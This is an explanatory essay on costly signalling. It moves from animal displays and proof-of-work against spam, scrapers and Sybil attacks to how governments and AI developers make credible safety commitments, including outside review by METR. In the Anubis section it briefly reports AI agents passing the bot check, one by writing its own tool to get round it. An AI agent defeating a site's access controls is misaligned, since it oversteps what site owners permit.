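Both experiments measured the cost of cheating, which is the right one for testing the theory. They didn't fully test the credibility condition, because it also depends on what a successful cheat would gain. A wasp might accept more fights, for example, if a false face won her a higher rank.

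Other studies measured the costs of animals' natural signals. *Disruptive viability selection on a black plumage trait associated with dominance* found that sociable weavers with small or large bibs survived better than those with medium ones. The study suggests that social costs keep the bibs honest. But it didn't alter any bird's bib, so it couldn't measure the cost of a dishonest signal.

The same problem affects some of the best-known evidence against the handicap principle, which Számadó and colleagues reviewed in 2023. McCarty's work suggests that chicks use much less energy to beg than biologists had often assumed. McCullough and Emlen concluded that large horns are only a small burden to beetles. Askew found that the peacock's train doesn't hinder the bird's movement, and Thavarajah and colleagues found that it doesn't handicap the bird's running.

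These results count against the claim that honest signals must be very costly, but they don't explain why the signals are honest. A train that barely burdens the males that have one could be reliable because a weak male would suffer badly from growing it, or unreliable because he wouldn't. To find out, researchers would have to give weak males longer trains, or make well-fed chicks beg like hungry ones, and compare the harm with the benefit.

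Energy and movement are only part of the cost of begging, which may also attract predators. If that danger is the same for hungry and well-fed chicks, Lachmann and colleagues would still expect honest begging to be costly, however little energy it uses.

Some fiddler crabs bluff. A male that loses his large claw can grow a replacement that makes him look stronger than he is. Penn and Számadó cite a study by Backwell and colleagues as evidence against the assumption that signals are usually honest. Finding bluffers shows that a signal is sometimes false, but it doesn't measure the cost of signaling for honest crabs or bluffers. A test of the theory would compare what a bluffer gains when rivals back down with what he loses when one of them fights.

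### What trade-off theory predicts

Számadó and colleagues call their alternative to the handicap principle signaling trade-off theory. In a trade-off, a sender gives up some of one thing to get more of another, such as survival for mates. The theory predicts honest signals when the trade-off is more favorable for high-quality senders than for low-quality ones, even if the signal has no cost for honest senders or benefits them directly.

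The trade-off account also predicts that a costly signal can be dishonest. A bird that pretends to have a broken wing takes a risk by attracting a predator, but the display is still deceptive. If a wing pattern involves the same trade-off for edible and toxic butterflies, both can produce it, and predators can't rely on it to identify the toxic ones. The handicap principle doesn't explain why such deception persists.

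Számadó and colleagues also predict that biologists will find trade-offs that differ between senders in every honest communication system. This would be hard to disprove, because it comes close to restating the credibility condition. It is easier to test the prediction that honesty should break down when a male is close to death. He has little future left to lose, so he should put more into attracting mates than his condition would normally justify. Many but not all studies have found this pattern, and one model suggests that the extra effort benefits the male only when death is imminent.

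## Can proof-of-work stop spam and fake identities?

Proof-of-work is evidence that a computer has spent effort on a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. It began as a way to make people spend computing effort, rather than money, to send email. Sending one more message costs a spammer almost nothing, so receiving it is little evidence that the sender thought it was worth reading. If every message needed a solved puzzle, someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but someone writing to ten million strangers would need a lot of computers.

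Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed making senders solve a computational puzzle for each message in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, after one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. The puzzle had to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once could not reduce the computation needed for each, so spammers would gain no advantage from volume. In their example, an answer takes ten seconds to find and a hundredth of a second to check. The answer depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so it can't be reused for another message. Recipients could exempt their friends. An authority would hold a secret shortcut and could use it to solve puzzles quickly, for a fee, for bulk mailers it approved of.

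### Hashcash

*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simpler scheme that needs no authority. Back had proposed it in 1997 without knowing of the earlier paper. The scheme uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of zeros and ones. The same text always gives the same hash, but any change to the text changes the hash unpredictably, so the only practical way to get a hash of a particular form is trial and error.

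1. The sender's computer writes down the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number.
2. It hashes this text and looks at whether the result begins with k zeros.
3. If not, it changes the number and tries again.
4. The recipient's computer hashes the finished text once, checks the zeros, the address and the date, and makes sure that nobody has used the same text before.

Each required bit has a one-in-two chance of being zero, so finding an answer with k zeros takes 2^k tries on average, while checking it takes one. Because the search is random, about 37% of puzzles take longer than the average, and 5% take more than three times the average.

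Suppose k is 20, a computer tries 10 million hashes a second, and an hour of processor time costs $0.04. A puzzle then takes about a tenth of a second, and a million messages cost

1,000,000 × (2^20 ÷ 10,000,000) × ($0.04 ÷ 3,600) ≈ $1.17.

Each additional zero doubles the price.

| Zeros required | Average time per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 seconds | $1.17 |
| 26 | 6.7 seconds | $75 |
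| 30 | 107 seconds | $1,193 |

The puzzle is the same for honest and dishonest senders, so it can work only if an honest message is worth more to its sender than a spam message is to a spammer. It seems easy to set the puzzle's cost between those two values. In 2004, spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, or $50 per million. A puzzle with 26 zeros would have cost a spammer more than the message earned, but it would have cost an ordinary sender less than a hundredth of a cent.

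### Why no single price works

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would need to be and found two problems. The first is that advertisers could afford to pay spammers more, returning to the 0.1 cents per message that spammers had once charged. At the time, about 0.003% of spam messages led to a sale, so that price was worth paying if each sale brought a profit of at least $33, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and Laurie and Clayton assumed that the spammer wanted another $1 for the work, so each machine would have to send 2,000 messages a day to earn enough. To keep it below that number, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds.

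The second problem is that spammers can use other people's computers. A virus can make a computer solve puzzles without its owner noticing, and the spammer pays for neither the machine nor the electricity. The puzzle then costs the dishonest sender less than the honest one, and only the number of hours in a day limits the spam. If spammers controlled a million machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, or one every 346 seconds.

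The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. If each message required a 346-second puzzle, the machine would spend almost six hours a day on puzzles. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that many machines sent far more than the average.

| Aim | Time per puzzle | Customers over the daily limit | Customers over the hourly limit |
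|---|---|---|---|
| Make spam unprofitable | 43 seconds | 0.62% | 5% |
| Cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, despite a million stolen machines | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because many people switch on a computer and send several messages at once, while a spammer's machines run all day. The first row also allows for honest senders' computers being four times slower than spammers'. This difference would be larger without special puzzles like those in Dwork, Goldberg and Naor's *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, which depend on the speed of a computer's memory. Memory speed varies less between machines than processor speed, so these puzzles narrow the gap between rich and poor senders, but they do nothing about theft.

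Laurie and Clayton wanted spammers' limits to be many orders of magnitude above what honest users send, but the limits came out only four to eight times higher. Back objected that a sender might have to solve a puzzle only when first writing to someone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that he and Clayton had tested proof-of-work on its own, and that such additions would bring complications.

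### A price that depends on the sender

Liu and Camp (2006) answered in *Proof of Work can Work* that the amount of work doesn't have to be the same for everyone. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender's computer must work for 350 seconds on each message. After 14 messages that the spam filter doesn't flag, the time drops to 10 seconds. If the filter flags a message, the time goes back to 350 seconds for the next 14.

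Liu and Camp simulated a system in which the work required to send a message depends on the sender's record, instead of being the same for everyone. They assumed a spam filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. On average, spammers spent 349 seconds per message and honest senders spent 52.

Most of the honest sender's 52 seconds comes from false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, there is a 13% chance that it flagged at least one of the sender's last 14. At 5%, that chance is 51%, and the average time for honest senders rises to about 184 seconds. Missed spam matters much less. Even if the filter caught only half of all spam, spammers would still average almost 350 seconds, because they would rarely get 14 messages in a row past it.

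This scheme requires a lot of computing from newcomers, about 82 minutes for their first 14 messages. Liu and Camp defended this by citing an industry estimate that more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was spam or malicious. The requirement also stops a spammer, or an AI agent, from discarding a bad reputation and starting again under a new name.

The scheme depends on a good spam filter, but a filter that catches 99% of spam could delete it. According to the cryptocurrency website Nakamoto, a few large email companies brought most spam under control with machine learning and reputation systems, which removed the need for Hashcash. By 2004, Back himself was using Hashcash more modestly, to keep filters from blocking legitimate email. A solved puzzle can be useful evidence that an email is legitimate even if it takes too little computation to deter a spammer.

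### Anubis and AI scrapers

Proof-of-work has returned as a defense for websites. Programs called scrapers copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models, and their traffic can slow a small site or take it offline. In a 2025 survey of online cultural collections by the Engelberg Center at New York University, 39 of 43 respondents reported increased traffic, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to reply.

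Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso, is a well-known defense against AI scrapers. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* describes how it sits in front of a website and sends a puzzle like Hashcash's to any visitor whose software identifies itself as an ordinary browser. A browser that returns the right answer gets a pass for a week. By default, the hash must begin with 16 zero bits, which takes about 65,500 tries. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle of the same difficulty in *NGCAPTCHA* and found that browsers typically solved it in one or two seconds.

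This cost is negligible. In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy measured about 2 million hashes a second on a free Google cloud computer. At that speed, solving the puzzle for 11,508 websites, his rough guess at how many might use Anubis, would take six minutes a week. At $0.04 an hour for processor time, that costs less than half a cent. The same machine could solve 100,000 of these puzzles in under an hour. Ding and colleagues estimate that this would take an attacker several days of computing, which is roughly right for a single browser.

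Harder puzzles burden human visitors before they burden scrapers. A Hacker News user called semiquaver found a site whose puzzle required 24 zeros, which took a new iPhone's browser about three minutes. The same phone could do the work in a fraction of a second with a program written for its processor. A scraper's operator needs to write such a program only once, while ordinary visitors have to use their browsers.

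But Anubis also tests whether a visitor is running a real browser. On the blog of Tigris Data, a storage company, Iaso describes this as its main function. The simplest scrapers download pages without running the code in them, so they never attempt the puzzle. Running a full browser takes more memory and processing than downloading a page, and over millions of pages that may use more computing resources than the puzzle does.

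Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites and sent 12 automated tools to visit them. Anubis stopped all three simple scrapers, but none of the three programs that control a real browser and none of the six AI agents. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, reports that an AI agent that encountered Anubis wrote its own tool to get past it.

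Websites report mixed results, as expected if the outcome depends on which scrapers visit. One contributor to a forum thread on *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB* reported 60% to 70% less traffic and no complaints from blocked visitors, though such visitors may leave without complaining. Codeberg, a site where programmers share code, found Anubis effective until scrapers learned to bypass it, according to *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*. Jonathan Corbet, who runs the Linux news site LWN, had held off installing such a system because he expected scrapers to learn to bypass it once it hindered them.

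Most visitors wait a second or two per site each week. People with slow phones wait longer, and Iaso acknowledges that Anubis locks out people who use text-only browsers, turn off JavaScript or can't update an old machine. Anubis can also keep a site out of search engines. Some sites exempt visitors they know, much as Dwork and Naor exempted friends. At Duke University Libraries, for example, people on the university's network generally don't see the check.

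Anubis's developers call the puzzle a "hack" and a "good enough" placeholder in their design notes, meant to give them time to find better ways to recognize automated browsers. Once they can do that, known legitimate visitors won't need to solve a puzzle. Meanwhile, Iaso announced in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* (2026) that the next version will offer a puzzle that uses a lot of memory, which reduces the advantage of specialized hardware.

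Another approach is to make AI agents generate a lot of text before they can enter a website. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) designed word puzzles for this purpose in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*. Solving a puzzle costs up to 9.2 times as much as creating it. An AI agent solved all the puzzles on a test website in two to five minutes. Human participants took 11 minutes and solved only some of them, so a site that wants human visitors would need another way to let them in.

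### One party, many names

A proof-of-work puzzle can limit how much each visitor does, but it doesn't show how many visitors there are. Back noted that one client can easily pose as many, and that Hashcash allocates access by computing power, not by person. This is a weakness when each person should count only once, as in online votes or product reviews. Computer scientists use the term "Sybil attack" for one party creating false identities to pass for many. The name comes from a book about a woman said to have multiple personalities.

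John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that puzzles do little to stop one person from creating many identities. Suppose a website gives an account to anyone whose computer solves a puzzle within a minute, and makes the puzzle easy enough for a cheap phone. Someone with a computer 500 times as fast can open 500 accounts in that minute. If the site doesn't test everyone at the same time, the owner of a single cheap phone can open 1,440 accounts a day by solving one puzzle after another. Requiring a set number of existing users to vouch for each new one doesn't help either, because an attacker with that many fake accounts can use them to vouch for any number of others.

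Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Those conditions require everyone to have similar resources and the system to test all identities at once.

### Counting computing power

Bitcoin, the digital currency that the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008, avoids the problem of fake identities by basing influence on computing power. Its users have no bank to record payments, so they have to agree on which payments came first, or someone could spend the same coin twice. If each account had a vote, an attacker could get a million votes by creating a million accounts.

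Computers called miners collect payments into blocks, each of which contains the hash of the block before it. To add a block, a miner must find a number that gives the block a low enough hash, which is a variant of Hashcash's puzzle. The software adjusts the difficulty so that miners find a block about every ten minutes, and users accept whichever valid chain of blocks took the most work. A miner with 10% of the computing power finds about 10% of the blocks, however many names it uses.

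Proof-of-work makes a block a costly signal that works through differential benefit. An honest block and a fraudulent one cost the same to produce, but the miner's reward of new bitcoins and fees is worth something only if other users accept the block. They can check it in moments and will reject it if it contains a forged payment.

But checking can't expose every fraud. An attacker could pay for something in bitcoin, wait for the goods, and then publish a longer chain of valid blocks in which the payment never happened. An attacker with 10% of the computing power who is six blocks behind has only a (0.1/0.9)^6 chance, about 1 in 530,000, of ever catching up. One with more than half the computing power is certain to catch up eventually.

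### Budish's limit

The economist Eric Budish asked in 2018 what it would cost to deter an attacker who can buy or rent that much computing power. Let R be the reward for each block. Mining is open to anyone, so miners keep joining until their total spending per block is about R. Let an attack cost as much as honest miners spend on *a* blocks, after subtracting any rewards the attacker collects along the way. If a successful attack is worth V, deterring it requires

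a × R ≥ V, or R ≥ V/a.

R is paid for every block, but an attacker gains V only once. If *a* is 10, deterring a $1 million theft takes $100,000 per block, or about $5.3 billion a year. Deterring a $10 million theft takes ten times as much.

A sparrow whose bib exaggerates its status could face a far higher cost than honest sparrows bear at equilibrium. In Bitcoin the two costs are tied together, because lying costs a fixed multiple of what honest miners spend every ten minutes, which they spend even when nobody attacks.

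The limit is less strict if miners need specialized chips. An attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make those chips worthless, so an attacker who owned them would lose much more than the running costs. Budish replied that the currency would then be safe only because an attack would ruin it. The loss wouldn't deter a hostile government, or an investor who has bet on the price falling.

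### Deposits and people

Proof-of-stake replaces computing power with deposits. Ethereum, a digital currency, switched to this system in 2022. Participants called validators deposit coins and vote on blocks in proportion to their deposits, so dividing the money among many accounts gains them no extra voting power. The software treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of the deposits have signed it. Two conflicting histories can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits sign both. The two signatures prove the offense, and the software destroys the offenders' deposits.

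This breaks the link that Budish identified. Suppose validators have deposited $10 billion and could have earned 4% a year on it elsewhere. Honest participation costs them $400 million a year, while an attack would destroy at least $3.3 billion. If Bitcoin's miners spent the same $400 million a year, an attack would cost only about $76,000 with *a* at 10. Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden later proved that a proof-of-stake system can make such attacks expensive without a collapse in the currency's value. The proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits.

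A deposit deters only offenses that the software can prove. Two conflicting signatures are easy to prove, but a validator who ignores someone's payments is hard to distinguish from one with a bad connection. Validators who have withdrawn their deposits have nothing left to lose by signing a false version of old history, so a newcomer must get a recent block from a trustworthy source.

Neither system shows how many people are involved. Personhood credentials are meant to do that. In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues describe a digital credential that an issuer, such as a government, gives to each person at most once, for instance after checking an identity document or scanning an iris. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are. The holder has the same pseudonym on every visit to a website, so one credential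 can't open two accounts there. Their pseudonym is different on each website, so websites can't use it to link the holder's accounts.

| System | What is scarce | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work | Computing power | A computer did the work | Who paid for it, or how many people took part |
| Proof-of-stake | Coins | Someone will lose money for a provable offense | How many people hold the coins |
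| Personhood credential | People whom an issuer has enrolled | The issuer counted this person only once | Whether that person is using the account, or is honest |

A personhood credential relies on the kind of authority that Douceur found necessary. A careless or corrupt issuer can give credentials to people who don't exist, and a person who enrolls with three issuers may get three credentials. People who lack documents or distrust the issuer may end up without a credential.

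Holders can also lend or sell their credentials, or hand them to an AI agent. A liar then has to pay the price of borrowing someone else's for each false account. If that is $20, a thousand false accounts cost $20,000, while an honest person only has to enroll to get a first account. A proof-of-work puzzle can't create this difference because it requires the same work for every account.

An email provider could use this difference to spare newcomers the 82 minutes of computing in Liu and Camp's scheme. It could let each credential holder send 60 messages a day without solving a puzzle and require a hard puzzle for any more. If spam earns 0.1 cents per message, 60 messages earn 6 cents, so a spammer would profit from borrowing a credential only if it cost less than 6 cents a day. Businesses that send thousands of legitimate messages would still need a separate arrangement, as they did in 1992.

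## How can governments and AI developers show what they intend?

A worker who proves able at 22 will probably still be able at 25, but a government or company that means well this year may not next year. An election can bring in new leaders, and a breakthrough can make an old promise much harder to keep.

Suppose a government sends a signal that proves it has no wish to attack its neighbor. If each of the next two elections has a 15% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of them will. The neighbor could trust the signal and still have good reason to arm itself against a future government.

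### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to back up its words. It can incur a sunk cost, such as burned money, which it loses whatever happens next, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars often confused signaling with commitment before Fearon separated them.

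The difference matters when intentions can change, because a sunk cost can show only what a government wants today, while tied hands can also change what its successor does. Suppose a government promises never to use a new cyberweapon against its neighbor, and using it would bring a gain of 5. If the government spends 8 to show its sincerity, that money is gone, and a later government would still be 5 better off using the weapon. If breaking the promise would instead lose alliances worth 8, any government that used the weapon would be 3 worse off.

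*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base in a country it has promised to defend. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war as it threatened.

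*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on what the sender does later? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building large facilities for testing AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test AI models |
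| Installment | Later | No | Keeping accounts of how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

The report defines costly signals as those for which the sender incurs a penalty if it backs down. This definition covers tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down.

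Installment costs have an advantage when intentions can change. A government can stop keeping accounts of its chips, and others may notice when it does. Continued accounting is therefore evidence about the government now in power, whereas a testing facility built ten years ago is evidence only about the government that built it.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that it is harder for a government to reassure a rival that it won't fight than to make the rival believe its threat to fight.

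Threats can rely on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public commitment. A leader who vows to defend an island looks weak if she backs down. If she intends to fight, she won't suffer that damage, so she can make the vow as strong as she likes. Fearon concluded that a half-hearted threat suggests weakness, because a determined leader would have gone further.

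The risk of angering voters adds less credibility to a leader's promise of restraint than to a threat, because voters who distrust a rival may not mind if their leader breaks a promise to it. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, and others in which they didn't appear at all. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore usually has to give something up, such as weapons it could have used.

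The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how much a state must give up to show that it is peaceful. It must give up more than an aggressor would gain by exploiting its rival's trust, and less than a peaceful state would gain from cooperation. Suppose cooperation is worth 8 to a peaceful state, compared with an arms race, and an aggressor would gain 5 by attacking a rival that trusted it. A peaceful state would then still benefit after giving up 6, while an aggressor would lose more than it gained.

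| Cost of the gesture | Peaceful state ends up with | Aggressor ends up with | Who would make the gesture, if the rival trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | Both |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | Only the peaceful state |
| 9 | −1 | −4 | Neither |

This is another case of the credibility condition, based on differential benefit. Some gestures also have differential cost. For example, scrapping tanks is a greater sacrifice for a state that was planning to use them.

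But scrapping tanks also exposes a peaceful state to other enemies. If a gesture that costs 6 adds 3 in danger from a third country, the peaceful state won't make the gesture, and so can't be told apart from an aggressor. Yoder finds this problem in most of the gestures that scholars have proposed. Arms control, for example, is convincing only if it favors the other side, which makes it risky for an honest government.

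A shift in power is a more serious obstacle, because an aggressor that is becoming stronger can behave well until it no longer has to. Suppose it would gain 20 instead of 5 by waiting. A gesture would then have to cost more than 20 to deter the aggressor from making it, and less than 8 to be worthwhile for a peaceful state, so no gesture works. Yoder thinks this is why American observers found China's intentions so hard to read in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with American-led institutions, but a hostile China would have done so too, because cooperation helped it grow. A rising state's threats, by contrast, are informative, because a state that is willing to fight today will be more willing when it is stronger.

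Rivals may also disagree about which issue a gesture addresses. A country that shares its research on AI safety may care about preventing accidents and still want its neighbor's territory. A government making a threat has a reason to be clear about which issue matters most to it, because it wants concessions on that issue. A hostile government offering reassurance would rather leave its priorities unclear.

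### How people read costs

In a real crisis, the receiver gets a costly signal along with other information, so it's hard to tell what persuaded them. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible*, therefore ran three controlled experiments on sunk costs and reported gaps between how senders used costs and how receivers responded to them. A government that spends heavily to signal its intentions may overestimate how well its rival has understood them.

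Quek's later experiments compared all four kinds of cost. High costs of every kind could make a signal more credible, but among low costs, only reducible ones could. Perhaps this is because people notice that a reducible cost, such as building a bomb shelter, is useful mainly to a country that expects a war. The experiments concerned threats, so the same ranking may not hold for reassurance.

Receivers can also trust a message too much because it took effort to send. In Bradley's *Real-effort and Communication* (2024), people trusted promises more often when the promises had taken more effort to send, although the people who sent them were no more trustworthy. When Bradley asked the receivers directly, they didn't say that such promises were more reliable. A company that publishes a long safety document could benefit from the same reaction, whatever the document contains.

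### Anthropic's delayed chatbot

*Decoding Intentions* gives two examples of AI companies trying to show that they are responsible. OpenAI published a "system card", a document about a model's risks and how the company tested it, alongside its GPT-4 model in 2023. Anthropic delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. As Orland (2023) reported, the CSET paper described this as a deliberate decision not to turn the technology into a product. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up a race between AI companies.

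The report counted the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic gave up future revenue it could not recover. It concluded that this made the company's commitment to safety more credible, and described the motive as promoting good industry practice rather than winning customers later.

The delay is a credible sign of caution only if a careless company would not have copied it. Suppose the delay cost $100 million in revenue, and a reputation for caution was worth $150 million in customers and recruits. If the reputation was worth that much to any company, a careless one would have delayed too. The delay distinguishes a cautious company from a careless one only if the reputation was worth less than $100 million to the careless company, perhaps because it expected its later conduct to ruin the reputation.

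The cost may also look larger in hindsight. The signal's credibility depends on how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait, and few people knew how popular chatbots would be until ChatGPT came out. Outsiders can't observe what Anthropic expected, or how close Claude was to being ready.

The comparison caused trouble because Toner was on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her in an email and said the report had put the company at risk during a federal investigation. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which cites *The New Yorker*, Altman then tried to force Toner out by turning other directors against her. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thought the report was only a pretext and that Altman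 wanted to replace Toner with someone loyal to him. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days.

These accounts, which rely largely on unnamed insiders, suggest that praising a competitor was costly for a director of OpenAI, but they don't establish that the report caused the crisis. Such a cost is some evidence that Toner meant what she wrote, but it doesn't show that she read Anthropic's motives correctly.

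Anthropic held back another model in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected technology partners access to the model. Anthropic said the model was too good at hacking to release widely and that defenders needed time to prepare.

Withholding a model costs its developer sales but can bring benefits. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and it can keep using the model itself. When Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model in August 2026, Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* listed several possible reasons for withholding it. The model might be too dangerous or might help competitors catch up, but it might also be specialized for the company's own work, in which case keeping it private would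 cost little.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

AI companies also publish safety policies describing what they will do if their models become dangerous. They are trying to commit themselves publicly, since a company that breaks its policy can expect criticism from customers, employees and governments. The commitment is limited because the company can usually rewrite the policy.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

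A company may make such a promise sincerely and still break it later. Suppose breaking the promise would cost the company $1 billion in lost trust. If a pause would cost $500 million, the company keeps its word. If the market grows until a pause would cost $5 billion, the company breaks its word, even though it cares about safety as much as before. The reasons both companies gave would also lead an honest company to avoid an unconditional promise, much as a peaceful state hesitates to scrap its tanks. A conditional promise is therefore only weak evidence of bad intentions, though it also offers little reassurance.

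Outsiders may not even be able to tell when a company breaks its word. Fortune (2024) reports that Jan Leike, who jointly led the OpenAI team working on how to control highly intelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He said management had no intention of giving the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. The public learned of the complaint because Leike was willing to leave and criticize his employer. However, he soon joined Anthropic, which would have reduced what he gave up by leaving.

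*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how its meaning might change once people have an incentive to send it. A company can easily publish a policy it doesn't follow if no one can check. The policy may also become less informative once investors and governments expect every developer to have one.

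Calling for regulation is another way for a company to show concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", and later proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A limit on everyone would cost Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, and Anthropic might profit if the limit made it harder for competitors to catch up. A company could support such a law out of sincere concern or self-interest, so its support is weak evidence of which one motivates it.

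### Letting an outsider look

A developer can let an outside organization examine it instead of asking for trust. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, and METR took no payment.

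METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

A company can send a costly signal with differential cost by letting in outside reviewers. Any company that does so loses some staff time and risks a leak, but one with something to hide also risks exposure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what a reviewer can find. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its own research by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, which METR could read, the company conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

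METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that measures its own compliance can resolve close calls in its own favor, and a reviewer makes that harder.

However, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's work, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A right to redact weakens the signal, because a company with something to hide would have less to fear from a reviewer if it could delete the reviewer's evidence.

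METR could still say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the missing parts, and it was free to publish its main conclusions. The public therefore knows what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasons. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That division is one of the more useful facts for outsiders, because Leike's complaint had also been about resources for safety.

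Readers then have to decide whether to trust METR. It acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to AI companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. But in May, METR (2026) had said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A reviewer that mainly wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic would have found that harder to publish, so the criticism makes METR's later judgments more credible.

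METR's main finding may have both hurt and helped Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) presented it as worrying, but an investor might be pleased that a company's products were improving twice as fast as before. The more the finding pleases investors, the weaker its publication is as evidence of Anthropic's openness.

The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On December 4, 2026, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give a parliamentary committee the full report. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that her reasoning added to concerns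 that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

A refusal is more informative when companies are asked to report confidentially, as Byrne requests, than when they are asked to publish. Suppose half of all AI companies have something to hide. If they are asked to publish a report, both kinds of company refuse in order to protect their trade secrets, so the chance that a company that refuses has something to hide is still 50%. If they are asked to share the report confidentially with a committee, suppose 90% of companies with nothing to hide would agree, compared with 20% of the others. There would then be an 89% chance that a company that refused had something to hide. That figure would be lower if companies expected the committee to leak.

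### Could the United States promise restraint?

Governments may face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States is about to develop AI that would let it overpower any other country and keep that advantage indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible, but a rival might attack first if it feared this outcome. The United States would therefore want to show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

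They adapt Fearon's model to this case. Suppose an early war would leave each side 10 worse off. An aggressive American government would gain 50 by using its advantage, and a restrained one would gain nothing. The table shows how each would end up if a signal persuaded the rival not to attack. A signal is worth sending only if the result is better than −10, the result of a war.

| Signal | Restrained government | Aggressive government | Would the aggressive government use its advantage? |
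|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 5 | −5 | 45 | Yes |
| Sunk cost of 20 | −20 | 30 | Yes |
| Penalty of 20 for using the advantage | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Penalty of 60 for using the advantage | 0 | 0 | No |

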